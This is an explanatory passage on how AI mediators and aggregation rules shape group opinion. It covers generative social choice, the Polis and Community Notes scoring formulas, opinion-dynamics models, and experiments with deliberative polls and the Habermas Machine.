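Repetition makes this worse. Suppose every draft the mediator offers is at least 0.2 above the group's current median, and everyone moves halfway to the winning draft each round. The median rises by 0.1 a round. After five rounds it is at 0.9, and even Cara is more in favour than Ann was at the start.

Letting participants add drafts would solve the problem in this example, because a draft at 0.4 would beat any of the mediator's. *Habermolt* does something like this with the AI agents that represent its users. Each agent can read all the opinions in a deliberation and add a candidate statement if an important position seems to be missing. The platform places the new candidate in the middle of every existing agent's ranking, where it stays until that agent reconsiders, and runs the Schulze vote again.

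Having many agents write opinions helps less if they write similar ones, because together they could narrow the options much as a single mediator does. In one Habermolt deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Across the platform, such opinions had an average similarity of 0.745 (on a measure where identical texts score 1), compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is tentative.

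### Guarantees for a slate of statements

Generative social choice directly addresses control over the options by requiring that the output be fair compared with every statement anyone could have written. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues (2023) use a language model to predict how much each participant would agree with a new statement and to write statements that a chosen part of the group would strongly support.

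The starting point is justified representation, a standard from the theory of committee elections. For a slate of k statements and n participants, it requires that whenever at least n/k participants all agree with the same statement, at least one of them agrees with something on the slate. With 100 participants and five statements, the standard applies to any group of at least 20 people who share a position.

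Choosing the five most popular statements can violate justified representation. If 80 people support one position and 20 support another, the top five may all be versions of the majority's view, but at least one must represent the 20.

Fish and colleagues also introduce a stronger version, balanced justified representation, which assigns an equal number of participants to each statement on the slate. It rules out any case where a group of n/k people all rate their assigned statements below some level and would all rate the same alternative statement above it. In the example, four statements must go to the majority and one to the minority. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at 0, a reader who gave the five statements equal attention would get an average of 0.8, which is also the plain average of the 100 opinions.

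The procedure builds the slate by looking for the statement that 20 people would support most strongly, assigning it to them, and repeating the search with the remaining people. The guarantee covers statements nobody has proposed, so a mediator can't satisfy it by offering a narrow range of statements.

These guarantees depend on the language model finding the best statement and predicting agreement correctly. A model that fails to generate the minority's position, or mispredicts who would support it, can leave that position out. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends the guarantees to models whose answers are only approximately optimal and to slates with a limit on their total length. Both versions guarantee little when a mediator must produce a single statement, because n/k is then the whole group and justified representation requires something only when every participant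 agrees with the same statement.

### How Polis scores consensus

Polis doesn't write statements itself. Participants submit them and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula it uses to find common ground, which multiplies the rates of agreement in the different opinion groups:

C = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₘ, where Pg = (1 + agreeing votes in group g) / (2 + all votes in group g)

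The added 1 and 2 make a group's rate one half before anyone in it has voted, and they have little effect once many people have voted.

Compare two statements in a conversation with groups of 80 and 20 people:

| Support in the group of 80 | Support in the group of 20 | Overall support | Score without the added 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The less popular statement wins by a wide margin. Influence shifts towards small groups, especially those where a statement has few supporters. If a statement already has n supporters in a group, one more supporter there raises its score by a proportion of 1/n. For the statement with 78% support, that is 1/6 in the small group and 1/72 in the large one, so a vote in the small group counts 12 times as much.

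Suppose the 80 start at 1 and the 20 at 0, and the chance that a person agrees with a statement falls linearly from 1 at their own opinion to 0 at a distance of 1. A mediator that chose the statement with the most overall support would pick a statement at 1, and a mediator that averaged opinions would report 0.8. The Polis score is highest at 0.5, however large the majority is. If everyone moves halfway to the best-scoring statement each round, the group converges to 0.5 and the minority's final influence is 50%.

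That is worse than averaging on a question of fact where everyone's information is equally good, just as equal group weights could be in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. But it may be the protection a minority should have on a policy question, and Small and colleagues present the score as a guard against the tyranny of the majority.

The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. It codes votes as +1, −1 or 0, fills in missing votes with the statement's average, and reduces the table of votes to a two-dimensional map. K-means clustering then divides the participants on the map into two to five groups. If the software split the 20 into two groups because they disagreed about other statements, their low support would count twice. In the same example, the best-scoring statement would start at 0.33 and the group would end at 0.17. When drawing the groups, the software leaves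 out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

Polis also influences which statements people see. The chance that it shows someone a statement rises with the square of overall support, not support within each group. Other things being equal, a statement with 20% support gets a sixteenth of the priority of one with 80%. New statements temporarily get up to 81 times the priority, and statements that reveal which group someone belongs to also get extra priority, so a minority's statements can still be seen.

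*Opinion Groups*, The Computational Democracy Project's current documentation for Polis, still describes k-means clustering and calls the score "group informed consensus". It states that there is no single right way to find the groups. The choice of method partly determines whose agreement counts as common ground.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

Community Notes applies a similar idea to fact-checking on the social media platform X. Contributors write notes to correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes. Until 28 February 2022, a note was displayed if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. X then switched to a "bridging" rule that favours notes with support from people who usually disagree.

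Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the rating model at the centre of the current system. It predicts the rating that person u gives note n, where "helpful" is 1, "somewhat helpful" is 0.5 and "not helpful" is 0:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line that the system learns from the ratings alone. Their product raises the predicted rating if the rater and note are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that a note counts as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower.

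The Polis example shows how this changes people's influence. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the system has placed 80 raters at +1 and 20 at −1. For the note with 90% support in the larger group and 30% in the smaller, the model has to satisfy 0.9 = 0.5 + iₙ + fₙ and 0.3 = 0.5 + iₙ − fₙ, so iₙ is 0.1 and fₙ is 0.3. The note with 70% support in both groups gets an iₙ of 0.2 and an fₙ of 0, so it again ranks higher.

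These equations do not depend on the sizes of the two camps. Each camp has half the influence on iₙ, so a member of the smaller camp has four times the influence of a member of the larger one. For iₙ to reach 0.40, a note's approval rates in the two camps would have to average 90%. The real system also applies a penalty that pulls its estimates towards zero, especially for notes with few ratings. The penalty is five times heavier on iₙ than on the viewpoint factors, so the model attributes support to viewpoint where possible.

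The system can only detect agreement across the divide that its line represents. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that people disagree along at least two lines. One is left–right politics, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions. If two people with the same politics but opposite views of public health agencies both endorse a note, a model with one line may not detect that they agree across a divide.

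Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political disagreement, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. X may have been right to reject the rest, since the model with two lines also gave them low helpfulness scores. But a model with a single line doesn't capture the support these notes had from people with one attitude to institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos argue for a rule that allows more than one kind of disagreement.

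In Community Notes, a small minority also does most of the rating, and correcting for viewpoint doesn't fix this imbalance. The Gini index for ratings is 0.718, where 0 means that everyone casts the same number of ratings and 1 means that one person casts them all.

Models with fixed weights leave out the possibility that people may change their behavior when the rule changes. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch to bridging. After the switch, contributors' estimated positions were less sharply divided into two camps, and a measure of how cleanly their ratings of one another split them into opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649. Yet the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, so contributors criticized one another more, but less predictably along camp lines.

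This was an observational comparison, and the platform was changing in other ways at the same time. Contributors who were active in both periods showed the same pattern, so new arrivals alone don't explain it. Independent evaluators scored a sample of the later notes higher on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, so it is less clear whether the notes themselves improved. Fewer notes received a verdict under the bridging rule than under the majority rule.

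### When a moderate summary prevents polarisation

A summary can report the average opinion exactly and still change where the group ends up. In Araújo's model, this happens because people are drawn to nearby views and repelled by distant ones. Opinions run from −1 to 1. In the main example, people move towards positions less than 0.6 away, ignore those between 0.6 and 0.9 away, and move away from those further away. Repulsion is 0.4 times as strong as attraction would be at the same distance.

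Suppose half the group is at 0.5 and half at −0.5. The two halves are 1 apart, so direct contact drives them further from each other. A mediator summarises the discussion as a position at 0, the average. This position is only 0.5 from each half, so it attracts both.

Let β be the share of people's influence that comes from the summary. For a camp at distance y from the centre, direct contact pushes outwards with strength 0.4(1 − β)y. (The opposing camp is 2y away but makes up only half the group.) The summary pulls inwards with strength βy. The two cancel when:

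0.4(1 − β) = β, so β = 2/7, or about 0.29

In Araújo's simulations, camps that started at this distance moved to opposite extremes when β was below the threshold and reached consensus when it was above. The threshold depends on where the camps are. In an example with three camps, where one pair attracts, one is indifferent and one repels, the distance between the camps starts to shrink at a β of about 0.18.

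A summary that described both camps accurately would not prevent this polarisation, because each camp would find the other's position as repellent in the summary as in person. The moderate summary brings people together by leaving out how far apart their positions are. An audit that checked only whether the summary had the right average would not detect this omission.

Misreporting the camps' sizes instead shifts the average opinion. Suppose 55% of people are at 0.47 and the rest at −0.47, with β exactly at the threshold, so the distance between them stays constant. If the summary puts the larger camp at 52%, both camps drift towards the minority's side. In Araújo's example, the average opinion falls from 0.05 to −0.11. If the summary exaggerates the majority to about 61%, as some summarisers tend to do when measured, the average rises to 0.36 over the same period. In general, the average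 drifts at a rate equal to β times the error in the reported share times the distance between the camps, so the effect of a small error can accumulate as long as the camps remain apart.

Araújo describes the model as stylised and does not fit it to data. The values 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 are not based on measurements of how people respond to summaries, and the idea that people move away from distant views is a hypothesis. The value 2/7 is specific to this example, so it can't serve as a safe or necessary level of reliance for a real group. The model also leaves out the arguments in a summary.

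### Shared and personalised errors

A mediator can send everyone the same summary or write a separate one for each person. Suppose each summary contains a new random error at every update, and these errors average zero. An error in a shared summary pushes everyone the same way, whereas independent errors in personalised summaries push people in different directions and largely cancel in the group's average.

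Araújo works out the size of the difference. With σ as the typical error in a summary, h as the time between updates and T as the length of the discussion, the variance of the group's average is:

shared summary: β²σ²hT

personalised summaries: β²σ²hT / N

With a shared summary, the number of participants, N, does not affect how far the average drifts. If β is 0.45, the typical error is 0.05 and the summary is refreshed 800 times, the average typically ends about 0.03 from where it should be, whether the group has 30 members or 960. With personalised summaries, the typical deviation in a group of 960 is about 0.001. In both cases, the variance grows in proportion to time, so a discussion four times as long doubles the typical deviation.

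The errors cancel only if they are independent. If one language model writes all 960 summaries with the same bias, personalisation won't remove it. The formula for personalised summaries also assumes that they match the average opinion apart from random errors, and both formulas require each summary to be close enough to its reader's opinion to draw the reader towards it.

Large errors can break that last requirement, and personalisation creates more chances for such an error. In simulations with occasional large errors, at least one person received a summary too distant to attract them in 94% of runs with 480 personalised summaries, compared with 6% of runs with one shared summary.

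## What happens in groups of people without an AI mediator

The calculations so far assume that people move towards a weighted average of what they hear and don't correct for repetition. Experiments on questions with a known answer can test both these assumptions and whether hearing from others makes a group more accurate. Deliberative polls provide evidence of how discussion changes opinions on policy questions.

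### Whether people see through repetition

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, tested whether people learn as DeGroot's model assumes or as careful statisticians would. They ran the same game with 665 people in Indian villages in 2011 and with 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, in 2017.

Seven people played in each game. The experimenters showed them two bags, one holding five yellow balls and two blue, the other five blue and two yellow, and chose one at random. Each player received a private clue that pointed to the right bag with probability 5/7. In every round, players saw the earlier guesses of the people they were linked to, then guessed which bag had been chosen. A game lasted six rounds on average, and players earned money if their guess in a randomly chosen round was right.

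People in the experiment guess one of two colours, so they can't report an average. The experiment therefore uses a cruder version of DeGroot's rule, in which people follow the majority of the last guesses they saw, including their own. A Bayesian learner instead uses other people's guesses to infer their clues, allowing for the possibility that some of those people are naive.

The two kinds of learner behave differently in what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all see one another's guesses, and each also sees one outsider's. If all three guess yellow and every outsider guesses blue, each counts three yellows, including their own, against one blue and stays with yellow however long the game lasts. If a mediator correctly reported a blue majority in the wider group and they treated the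 report as one more guess, they would still stay with yellow, because it would lead by three to two.

A group made up entirely of Bayesian learners would score 0% in every row of this table:

| How often players behaved naively | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stayed with a wrong guess that Bayesian learners would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A player failed to copy a neighbour who saw everything they saw and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
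| A player could work out what most of the clues were, but still followed the neighbours' majority away from it | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| A player reacted to a neighbour who had no information they lacked | 93.1% | 61.4% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the mix of learners that best explained each group's whole sequence of guesses. The estimated share of Bayesian learners was 10% in India and 50% in Mexico. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, so the Mexican share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 86%.

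Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, corrected one of the original paper's propositions. Under the correction, copying a better-informed neighbour is the best policy only if that neighbour is better informed than all one's other neighbours. They note that the experimental results are unchanged.

The players had a map of the network and a written record of their neighbours' guesses, which should have made repetition easier to detect than in ordinary conversation. Most of the villagers still behaved naively. The students did better, but the two samples differed in country, year and recruitment as well as education, so the comparison can't show that education was the reason. The experiment also can't show that people average numbers, because the players had only two possible guesses.

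### Accuracy with and without a central person

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked 1,360 people recruited online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as how many candies a jar held or what percentage of a crowd wore hats, and paid them for accuracy. Everyone answered each question three times.

In each of 13 trials, 40 people formed a decentralised network, in which everyone saw the average answer of four others before revising their own. Another 40 formed a centralised network around one randomly chosen person, who saw the average answer of the other 39. Those 39 saw only the central person's answer. Eight control groups of 40 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

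The table gives the error of the group's average answer, where 1 is the standard deviation of people's first answers to the question:

| Group | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person on the correct side of the group's average | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person on the wrong side | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |

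In the decentralised networks, the average became more accurate in 12 of the 13 trials. Individuals improved more than the group average did, and their typical error fell from 0.99 to 0.76. The spread of answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55, so the groups were still well short of consensus after two revisions.

The centralised networks didn't reliably become more or less accurate overall. The group moved towards the central person's answer, so the effect on accuracy depended on whether that answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth. Even a central person who was further off than the average could help. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, a central answer of 120 still pulls the average towards the truth.

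DeGroot's model predicts this dependence on the central person. If everyone in such a network gives the same weight to their own answer, the central person eventually gets half of all the influence, as Ann did with her 1,000 followers. If that weight is 0.74, close to what the experiment's data suggest, the central person already has about 39% after two revisions.

Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of contacts, so if everyone had also given the same weight to their own answer, the group's average would not have changed. In a doctoral thesis with the same title, Becker (2018) attributes the improvement in these networks to differences in how much weight people gave their own answers. People whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, even after allowing for how far those answers were from their neighbours' average.

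Suppose the truth is 100, Ann answers 100 and Ben answers 200. If Ann moves a tenth of the way to Ben's answer and he moves halfway to hers, they reach 110 and 150, and their average falls from 150 to 130. Ann has more influence because she moves less. In the experiment, people who moved less tended to be right, and the groups in which this tendency was strongest also improved most.

This result does not mean that stubborn people know more in general, because different people were accurate on different questions. The correlation between a person's errors on different questions was only about 0.03 to 0.04, so a mediator could not have identified the best-informed participants from their record on earlier questions. On a contested policy question, people may also refuse to change their minds for reasons unrelated to what they know.

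Averaging described how individuals revised their answers well, but not completely. More than 80% of revised answers lay at or between the person's previous answer and the neighbours' average they had seen. The rest moved away from that average or went past it.

### When a dominant voice helps

Golub and Jackson proved that a large group finds the truth only if nobody keeps much influence, but their theorem assumes that people's errors average zero. People's guesses about large quantities often follow a different pattern, with most too low and a few much too high.

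*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the one by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. Errors were lower with decentralised influence when a bell curve fitted the first answers better than a skewed distribution did, and lower with centralised influence when the skewed distribution fitted better.

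Suppose a jar holds 500 candies, eight people guess 400 and two guess 1,900. The average is 700, so eight of the ten guesses are on the same side of the average as the true number. If one randomly chosen person dominates and the group moves a third of the way towards that person's guess, the average has an 80% chance of falling to 600, which halves its error from 200 to 100. It has a 20% chance of rising to 1,100, an error of 600. The expected error is still 200. Whether the dominant person helps depends on whether we measure how often the group improves or how large its errors are. A mediator that reported the median, 400, would have an error of 100 every time.

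In both of these network experiments, people saw only one another's answers. In open discussion, people can also talk at length and argue for their view. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, argue that discussion behaves like a centralised network even when everyone can hear everyone else, because persuasive or talkative people gain extra influence. They found that discussion made groups more or less accurate depending on how the first answers were distributed, while exchanging only numbers had a steadier effect. A caucus stops anyone from dominating the conversation, but the mediator may still give more weight to a participant who writes persuasively.

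### Online deliberative polls

Deliberative polls use open discussion, but with rules meant to keep it balanced. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed three polls run on Stanford University's online platform.

Polling firms recruit participants to represent the target population, and everyone answers survey questions on a scale from 0 to 10, with a "no opinion" option. In two of the three polls, the organisers randomly assigned some people to a control group that only answered the surveys. The others received the briefing and joined randomly assigned online rooms, typically of 5 to 12 people.

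Software moderates the rooms, keeping a visible queue and giving each speaker up to 45 seconds a turn. It doesn't summarise opinions or propose statements, so it isn't an AI mediator in the sense used here. The participants in each room write and rank questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in a session for all the rooms before the second survey.

The control group matters because people change their answers even when nothing happens between surveys. They may have reconsidered, or they may choose a 6 one day and a 7 the next. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the whole process but can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effects of the briefing or the experts. The published comparison also includes only people who completed both surveys, so the groups may differ if some kinds of people were more likely to drop out.

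### Reshuffled opinions

Researchers usually ask whether deliberation brings opinions closer together or drives them apart. Goyal and colleagues also ask whether people keep their places relative to one another. Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which takes every pair of participants and checks whether the one who was more in favour before is still more in favour afterwards:

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in the opposite order)

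If Ann, Ben and Cara start at 8, 4 and 0 and Ann drops to 3, one of the three pairs changes order, so τ is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. If all three move up by a point, or all move halfway to the average, τ stays at 1.

The two polls with control groups were both run in collaboration with Meta. The 2022 poll covered 32 countries and asked about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The 2023 poll covered four countries and asked about generative AI. The share of pairs in the table follows from the median τ:

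| | 2022 poll | 2022 controls | 2023 poll | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Questions | 71 | 71 | 44 | 44 |
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that changed order | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

The effect was very consistent but small. Opinions were reshuffled more among people who deliberated than among controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Deliberation changed the order of roughly three more pairs in every hundred, whereas just answering the survey twice changed the order of nearly a third or more.

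Variance, the usual measure of disagreement, fell on almost every question in the control groups. Among people who deliberated, it fell on most questions but rose on others, especially in 2022. Those with extreme views moved towards the middle slightly more than controls did.

Goyal and colleagues interpret the reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting together towards the average. That is plausible, but rank correlation can't confirm it, because τ would also fall if people had become confused or tired and answered more carelessly the second time.

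### Can averaging explain the reshuffling?

Goyal and colleagues argue that their results challenge models of opinion change, many of which fail to explain this mixing. In the simplest averaging model, everyone moves the same share β of the way towards a common summary. The gap between any two people then shrinks to 1 − β times its former size without changing sign, so nobody overtakes anybody else and variance falls.

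Separate rooms are part of the answer, because Goyal and colleagues calculate τ across all participants, not within each room. Suppose Ann is at 0.6 in a room that averages 0.2, and Ben is at 0.4 in a room that averages 0.8. If each moves halfway to their room's average, Ann ends at 0.4 and Ben at 0.6, which reverses their order.

This effect is too weak to explain the results. If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone in rooms of eight moves halfway to the room's average, about 9% of pairs of people change order, but the variance falls by two thirds. In the 2023 poll, the variance fell by a median of 9%. If people move just far enough to produce that fall, only about half a per cent of pairs change order.

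Random error in survey answers doesn't seem to explain all the extra reshuffling. Averaging would pull people's true opinions together but leave the error as large as before, so the error would change the order of more pairs. For this to explain all of the reshuffling, deliberation would have had to cut the total variance by nearly a fifth in 2022 and about a quarter in 2023. The median falls were 4% and 9%, and in 2022 the control group's variance fell by more than 4%.

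When people give different weights to what they hear, the order of their opinions can reverse. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Ann is at 0.8, Ben is at 0.6, and they both hear a summary at 0.2. If Ann moves 75% of the way to the summary and Ben moves 25%, Ann ends at 0.35 and Ben at 0.5. Unequal weights can also increase disagreement. If four people are at 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the two in the middle each move halfway to a different extreme, the variance rises from 0.125 to 0.156.

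Averaging models can therefore reproduce both patterns, but only by giving people unequal weights, which nobody has measured. Two survey answers per person are far too few to estimate who listened to whom. A stricter test would count the people who ended outside the range of opinions their room started with, because no weighted average of those opinions could put them there.

Stubbornness can sustain disagreement, but it does little to explain reshuffling because it keeps people close to their starting positions. It can change people's order only if some are more stubborn than others, in the same way that differences in reliance can.

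New information is the most natural explanation. The participants read a briefing and heard from experts, but a model where people hear only one another's opinions includes neither. The same fact can also move people in opposite directions. If Ann and Cara learned that fines raise turnout mostly among poorer voters, Ann might turn against compulsory voting because poorer people would pay most of the fines, while Cara might come to support it because poorer people would be better represented. A modeller could include this by adding a separate term to each person's update for what they learned. The model would then fit almost any result, unless someone measured in advance what people knew and how they were likely to respond to the briefing.

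### What people said and how opinions moved

The third poll, *Shaping Our Future*, provides some evidence about what changed people's opinions. In 2021, 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities met in 116 small groups to discuss eight proposals, including a national popular vote for president and a wealth tax. The poll had no control group, but Goyal and colleagues could match each group's transcript to its members' survey answers.

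The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to rate 6,232 statements on whether each opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2), how well examples or anecdotes backed it up, and how novel it was. Four human raters all agreed on the speaker's position for only 37.5% of a sample of 40 statements. The model's ratings were at least as close to the human consensus as a typical rater's.

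Group opinion moved in the direction of what members said. When a group's average statement was one point more supportive, its opinion after the discussion was about 1.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjusting for the group's starting opinion and the proposal. This difference was larger in groups that justified their statements better, reaching about 2.1 points with one extra point of justification on a five-point scale. Novelty made no detectable difference.

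People may have changed their minds while reading the briefing, and their statements may have reflected that change rather than caused it. To reduce this problem, Goyal and colleagues looked separately at people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of a group. These people's opinions also moved with the support they heard, by about 1.2 points for each point of support, and again moved more when the justification was better. The results are still correlations, and something else about a group could have affected both its discussion and its members' opinions.

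If the pattern is causal, averaging models have a weakness, because they fix how much weight Ben gives to Ann, whatever she says. In these discussions, the weight seems to have depended partly on whether speakers gave reasons. A mediator's summary might then move people more if it includes the group's arguments along with its average position than if it reports the same average position alone.

### Why opinion after discussion is a contested standard

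The second survey in a deliberative poll is the usual measure of informed opinion on policy questions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes deliberative polling as a form of influence that people often consider beneficial, unlike much other persuasion. The polls also seem to help people form a view. In the 2021 poll, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 14% to 3%. In the 2022 poll, it fell from 7.3% to 3.3%, while the control group's share fell only from 9.4% to 7.6%.

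But people can change their answers without becoming better informed. Becker's thesis distinguishes informational influence, in which people take others' views as evidence, from normative influence, in which they go along with the group to fit in. The thesis describes a 1955 experiment in which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people conformed less when they were anonymous than when they could see one another. A live discussion may therefore produce some agreement that a caucus would not. A survey taken afterwards records both kinds of change the same way.

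The outcome also depends partly on chance. If the link between support and opinion is causal, two people with the same starting view and the same briefing could end almost a point apart because one heard more supportive statements than the other. These differences largely cancel out when averaged across dozens of groups, but with only one or two groups, the result may depend heavily on who happened to be in them.

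The format of a discussion can also change its result. Goyal and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which people who already agreed became more extreme after talking to one another. They also cite a 2023 review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarisation, roughly half of which reported an increase in polarisation and half a decrease. Deliberative polls try to avoid like-minded groups by mixing participants at random, but the organisers still choose the proposals, the briefing and the experts. People who reject those choices have little reason to accept the result as what an informed public would think.

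Averaging over more groups reduces the effect of chance, but a slanted briefing would move every group in the same direction. Comparing polls on the same question that used briefings from different organisers would help show how much the result depends on the briefing.

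## Experiments in which an AI mediated between people

The Habermas Machine gives participants drafts describing what their group thinks, which the software that moderates Stanford's online polls does not do. In a *Science* study, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who ranked and criticised the drafts knowing that an algorithm had written them. Other researchers have since put language models into live group chats, where people also respond to one another.

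### How people rated the statements

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement from their mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

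Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion and slightly better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the group fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's advantage over the human mediators, none of whom was a professional, was therefore mostly in the writing.

Participants' critiques also improved the statements. People preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of choices. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, then compared statements the system had written using the critiques with statements it had written without them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

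### How much agreement increased

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tracked beliefs using the ratings people gave before and after the session. They measured "group agreement", the gap between the percentage of the group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60. Across the three main samples (1,692 people in 349 groups), this score rose by an average of about 8 percentage points. In the first sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

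When one person in a group of five switches sides, the score changes by up to 40 points. An average gain of 8 points is therefore equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one out of every five discussions.

The score depends only on which side people are on, so opinions can converge without changing it. When Ann, Ben and Cara relied equally on a mediator in the first example, their opinions moved from 0.8, 0.4 and 0 to 0.575, 0.475 and 0.375 in two rounds. They were four times closer together, but Ann was still in favour and the other two were still against, so their group agreement would not have changed. The score can also jump when someone near the middle moves slightly.

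Participants' reports suggest that many endorsed a statement without changing their minds. They reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds and moving towards the group's opinion in 30.1%. But when asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose their own original opinion in 33.3% of rounds and the final group statement in the rest. So in at least 27% of rounds, they reported no change yet chose the group statement over their own opinion.

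The more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their final positions depended on the initial views of others in their group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues take this as a sign that finding a good common statement helped people shift. The pattern could also arise because people who are open to other views are readier to endorse a group statement.

### Whether the mediator caused the convergence

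People learn what others think from a group statement, and that information alone might bring them together. To test this, the researchers recruited another 372 people, who rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement within their groups did not rise (the estimated change was a fall of half a point), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

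This result fits poorly with the averaging models, in which hearing other people's opinions is enough to start convergence. It also differs from Becker, Brackbill and Centola's experiments, where people moved towards others' estimates of facts. One explanation is that people give little weight to a stranger's view on a policy question but more to a text written to accommodate their own. In the models' terms, reliance on the mediator would be higher than the weight people give one another. The score may also have missed some movement because it counts only which side people are on.

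The people who rated one another's opinions had no critique phase, so they wrote less and saw no revised text. This is a second weakness in the comparison, because some of the extra agreement in the mediated groups could have come from criticising a statement.

The experiment with human mediators suggests that groups can converge without critiques, since it had no critique phase either. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. They suggest that the caucus format itself may bring people together, whoever writes the statement. But participants in those rounds had also read a statement from the Habermas Machine, so the result can't separate the two mediators' effects.

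### Influence on the text and influence on beliefs

In the 77% of rounds where people disagreed at the start, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. Judging by where the texts fell on the line from disagreement to agreement, the minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements.

The remaining 71% of the group had a weight of 0.64, so each minority member counted about 1.4 times as much as a majority member:

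(0.36 / 0.29) / (0.64 / 0.71) ≈ 1.4

The standard error of the 0.36 is 0.03, so values from about 1.05 to 1.8 are plausible. The increase probably occurred because the first statement appealed to the majority and the minority's critiques then moved the revision toward the minority's view.

These estimates cover only position. The position scores of people's written opinions explained 41% of the variation in their numerical ratings, so the method captures some, but not all, of what people meant. Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that a good common statement may introduce a new framing, which no weighted average of the original opinions can represent.

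*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a more direct check, which is to regenerate the text without one person's contribution. In the first example, the mediator's summary was at 0.5. Without Ann, whose opinion was 0.8, it would have been at 0.2, halfway between Ben and Cara. Including her moves the summary by 0.3, half the distance from 0.2 to her own opinion, so her weight is one half. A real language model would need several runs, because its wording changes each time even if the inputs don't.

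Although the revised text gave the minority extra weight, beliefs moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. People's ratings also moved towards the majority's position overall.

A simple averaging model could produce part of this. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at 0, a statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.36 is at 0.64, on the majority's side of the midpoint. Minority members who move most of the way to the statement cross the midpoint, but majority members who move toward it do not, so the majority grows even though the statement favours the minority.

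That doesn't explain why the average rating moved towards the majority as well. The average starts at 0.71, and if everyone relied equally on a statement at 0.64, it would fall. For it to rise, the minority must rely on the statement more than the majority does:

| Majority's reliance | Minority's reliance | Average after one round | Eventual consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
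| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

In the second row, the majority has 64% of the weight in the text but 78% of the final influence, because influence in a caucus is proportional to mediator weight divided by reliance. With these weights, the average moves towards the majority whenever the minority's reliance is more than about 1.4 times the majority's. Participants also saw the first statement, which gave the minority only its proportional weight, so a smaller difference in reliance might have been enough to move the average towards the majority.

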